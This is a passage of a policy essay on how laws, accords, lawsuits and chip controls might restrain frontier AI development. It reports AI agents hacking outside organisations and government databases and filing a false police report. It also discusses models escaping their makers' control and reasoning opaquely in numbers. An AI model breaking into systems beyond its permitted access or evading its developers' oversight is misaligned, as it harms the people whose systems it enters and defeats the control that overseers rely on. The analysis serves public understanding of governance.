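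| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document each model, and assess and reduce the serious risks of the most powerful ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines for breaking them since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety policy and follow it, report on new models and disclose serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
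| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European prohibitions come closest to a ban on kinds of AI, but they mostly concern uses. They prohibit, for example, manipulating people into harming themselves, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and reading employees' emotions at work. A company could build a model with opaque recurrence, or have a model design its own successor, without breaking any of them.

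The rules for general-purpose models come closer to regulating design because they require disclosure. Developers must keep technical documents that describe a model's architecture and main design choices, and the EU's AI Office can demand them. A regulator could therefore ask how many times Astra loops through its layers, which the public learned only from a leak. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses serious risks, so its developer has extra duties to test it and report incidents.

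Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, although Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model, and Constantin connects this report with the 2025 request for monitoring results. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. This promise is a result restriction, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself, as under the Seoul commitments. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

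These rules apply to any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based and whatever it has agreed to. But they generally exempt research and testing before release, so most of them may not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own AI research. After AI agents hacked into outside organisations, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), and legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

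California's law holds large developers to their published safety policies, so it would also cover a published promise to avoid opaque recurrence. But a developer could drop that promise by rewriting its policy, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

California's rules on new models apply only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer, so some of the most capable models in the world may not legally be frontier models in California. The state's technology department must review the definition every year from 2027, which might fix this.

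New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this clause and brought the law close to California's.

The fines also differ in size. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion for breaking Europe's rules on general-purpose models. A $1 million fine in California equals about ten minutes of that company's revenue. In the incentive inequality, a fine that small adds almost nothing to *L*, the loss from getting caught, so the law has to work mainly through publicity and the threat of lawsuits.

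### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies set dates for them on 3 December.

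| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from getting into other people's systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
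| Board committee | Hear from the other three and make sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The last date is the least binding. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to having standards but only to aiming to hold a board meeting. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

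The accord contains no penalty, though its text mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as a finished job, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The same day, senators blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory.

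Also on that day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord is fairly well suited to this problem, since executives would find it harder to ignore a board committee that hears directly from an auditor. But the accord concerns how carefully companies watch their models and doesn't rule out any kind of model, so a company could carry out all four layers perfectly and still build one that reasons entirely in numbers.

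The accord may have a little more legal force than its signatories intended. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that announced an auditor and then prevented the auditor from working might face a case. The penalty would be for the false statement, though, so a company could avoid it by promising less. The accord also doesn't bind companies that didn't sign it, which include Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer.

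### Lawsuits to stop AI development

Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for legislation. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they asked for two orders. The first would stop the companies from developing or releasing any system more capable than the best they had on that date. The second would require them to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones.

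If a judge agreed, the orders would be stricter than any restriction in force anywhere. Companies would face a capability ceiling and a ban on the most worrying form of recursive self-improvement, even though they had accepted neither. They would also find it hard to escape the orders by moving, because a court's order binds the company it names wherever that company is based.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over business practices that break some other law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

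- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that is as broadly capable as people, or more so;
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that might slip out of their makers' control.

The claims about hacking are the most conventional, because hacking is already a crime and the incidents have happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with them, alleging that OpenAI took days to discover the July attack by its agents, and that AI agents have since got into an Australian government health database and filed a false report with the Philadelphia police.

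Recursive self-improvement is much harder to attack this way, since no statute forbids it. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers conduct endangering a whole community. Other plaintiffs have used it against makers of lead paint and opioids. Those products had already hurt people, but a judge here would have to stop research largely because of harm it might cause. California judges can also refuse this kind of case if it would require them to settle complicated economic policy.

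The groups must also show that the practices cost them money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is stronger than it sounds.

If the plaintiffs won, the court would need a way to measure whether a new system was more capable than an old one, and developers can't agree on how to do that. If the ceiling applied to each company separately, it would freeze the current ranking, allowing Anthropic a stronger model than Meta. It would also leave every developer outside the case free to catch up. No court had ruled by mid-November.

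A narrower request may have a better chance. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November. OpenAI has said that it paused training its most capable models after the filing. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause before any ruling, but the company had other reasons to pause that month, including the incidents on government websites.

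### A lawsuit over slowing down

Companies can also be sued for agreeing to restrain themselves. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in September 2026, claiming that the companies had illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. Two months later, the same four companies were also defending a case that accused them of failing to slow down.

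American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, but it allows one company to slow down by itself, or several to do so independently because each thinks it wise. Executives who praise each other's restraint in public have not necessarily made an agreement, and the plaintiffs will have to show that they did. Anthropic's 14-day wait seems safe because Anthropic imposed it alone. A shared capability ceiling of the sort Pachocki wants would carry much more legal risk. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that slows them all down.

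Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A judge might also refuse to consider an AI company's argument that its agreement prevented a catastrophe. A defendant that loses a private antitrust case must also pay three times the damage.

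Berg and his colleagues didn't have to worry about antitrust law in 1974, because they were university scientists who weren't selling anything. For AI companies, antitrust law adds a legal risk to *keeping* a restriction, which the incentive inequality leaves out. The risk applies only to agreements between rivals, but each developer needs such an agreement to believe that the others will hold back.

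Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety. Altman has replied that companies needn't wait for one to work on safety. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to publish guidance.

Their caution is reasonable, since an exemption could shelter a cartel of companies with an incentive to keep newcomers out. Guidance would settle some easy questions, such as whether companies may share the results of safety tests. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit. To agree to slow down, companies would probably need a new law from Congress or protection under an existing one. The Defense Production Act, for example, gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a government-sponsored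 voluntary agreement. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic. It would be simplest for the government to impose the limit itself, because companies don't conspire with each other by obeying a law.

### Chinese developers and downloadable models

A limit imposed by Congress would not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek, and American courts have little power over companies with few American assets. Some Chinese developers have made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies made their own through a domestic industry alliance in December of that year. But neither set of commitments forbids building any particular kind of system.

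The United States can, however, limit their access to hardware. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, including chips made in other countries with American tools or designs. This is the clearest case in AI of a law reaching people who never agreed to it. It works through suppliers such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which need American technology and customers.

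Chip controls have weaknesses similar to those of the embryo funding ban. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. The US government may also loosen the controls in exchange for revenue. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The controls also limit how much computing power Chinese engineers have, but the engineers can use the chips they have for any architecture.

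Models that anyone can download are even harder to control. The strongest of them are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. If a regulator orders a company to withdraw a closed model, the company can switch it off, but a company can't switch off copies of a downloadable model on other people's computers. Owners of those copies can also change the model's design. In 2025 Sean McLeish and colleagues used some further training to convert ordinary downloadable models into recurrent ones, which run the same layers repeatedly. Anyone with enough computing power could do this to a model whose developer had kept every promise about recurrence.

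### What a few months are worth

The usual objection to restricting American developers is that others will soon build whatever the Americans give up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. On this view, a restriction would delay the restricted systems by seven months at most and then leave a less careful developer in the lead.

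This assumes that the followers would keep up their speed with nobody ahead of them. Part of that speed comes from the leaders. Followers can see which methods work, and American companies say that some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. If American developers stopped at their present level, a follower *g* months behind, progressing at a fraction *s* of its usual pace, would catch up after *g*/*s* months. A seven-month gap would take seven months to close at full pace, 14 at half pace and 28 at a quarter. Nobody knows the value of *s*. It is probably below one, but it is unlikely to be very low, because Chinese laboratories have published important methods of their own.

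Even a seven-month delay could be useful. The complete pause on recombinant DNA lasted about that long, and biologists used it to prepare a meeting and agree on safeguards. In AI, software companies could repair the flaws that the newest models find before downloadable models can find them too. Researchers could study an existing model, and Amodei thinks this would teach them a lot. But this would take planning, and a company that spends the delay preparing its next training run will have gained nothing for safety.

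How much a delay helps also depends on the danger. If the fear is that any sufficiently capable model could help someone make a pathogen, the delay only postpones the danger by seven months. The few companies in the lead are the right ones to restrict if the fear is instead that the first systems to automate AI research will escape control, because then it matters a great deal who builds those systems and how carefully.

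Design restrictions raise a different problem, because the leaders would keep working but at a disadvantage. The computing power needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, so seven months of better methods are worth a factor of about 1.9. A company with that lead could give up a design that was 1.5 times as efficient and still be two or three months ahead of a rival that used it, if both had the same hardware. If the forbidden design were ten times as efficient, the median guess of researchers the IAPS team asked about neuralese, the rival would end up about 18 months ahead. The gap would be smaller if the company had more chips than the rival, or if the rival took time to master the new architecture. But an American law against a design that valuable would probably not last unless China had a similar law.
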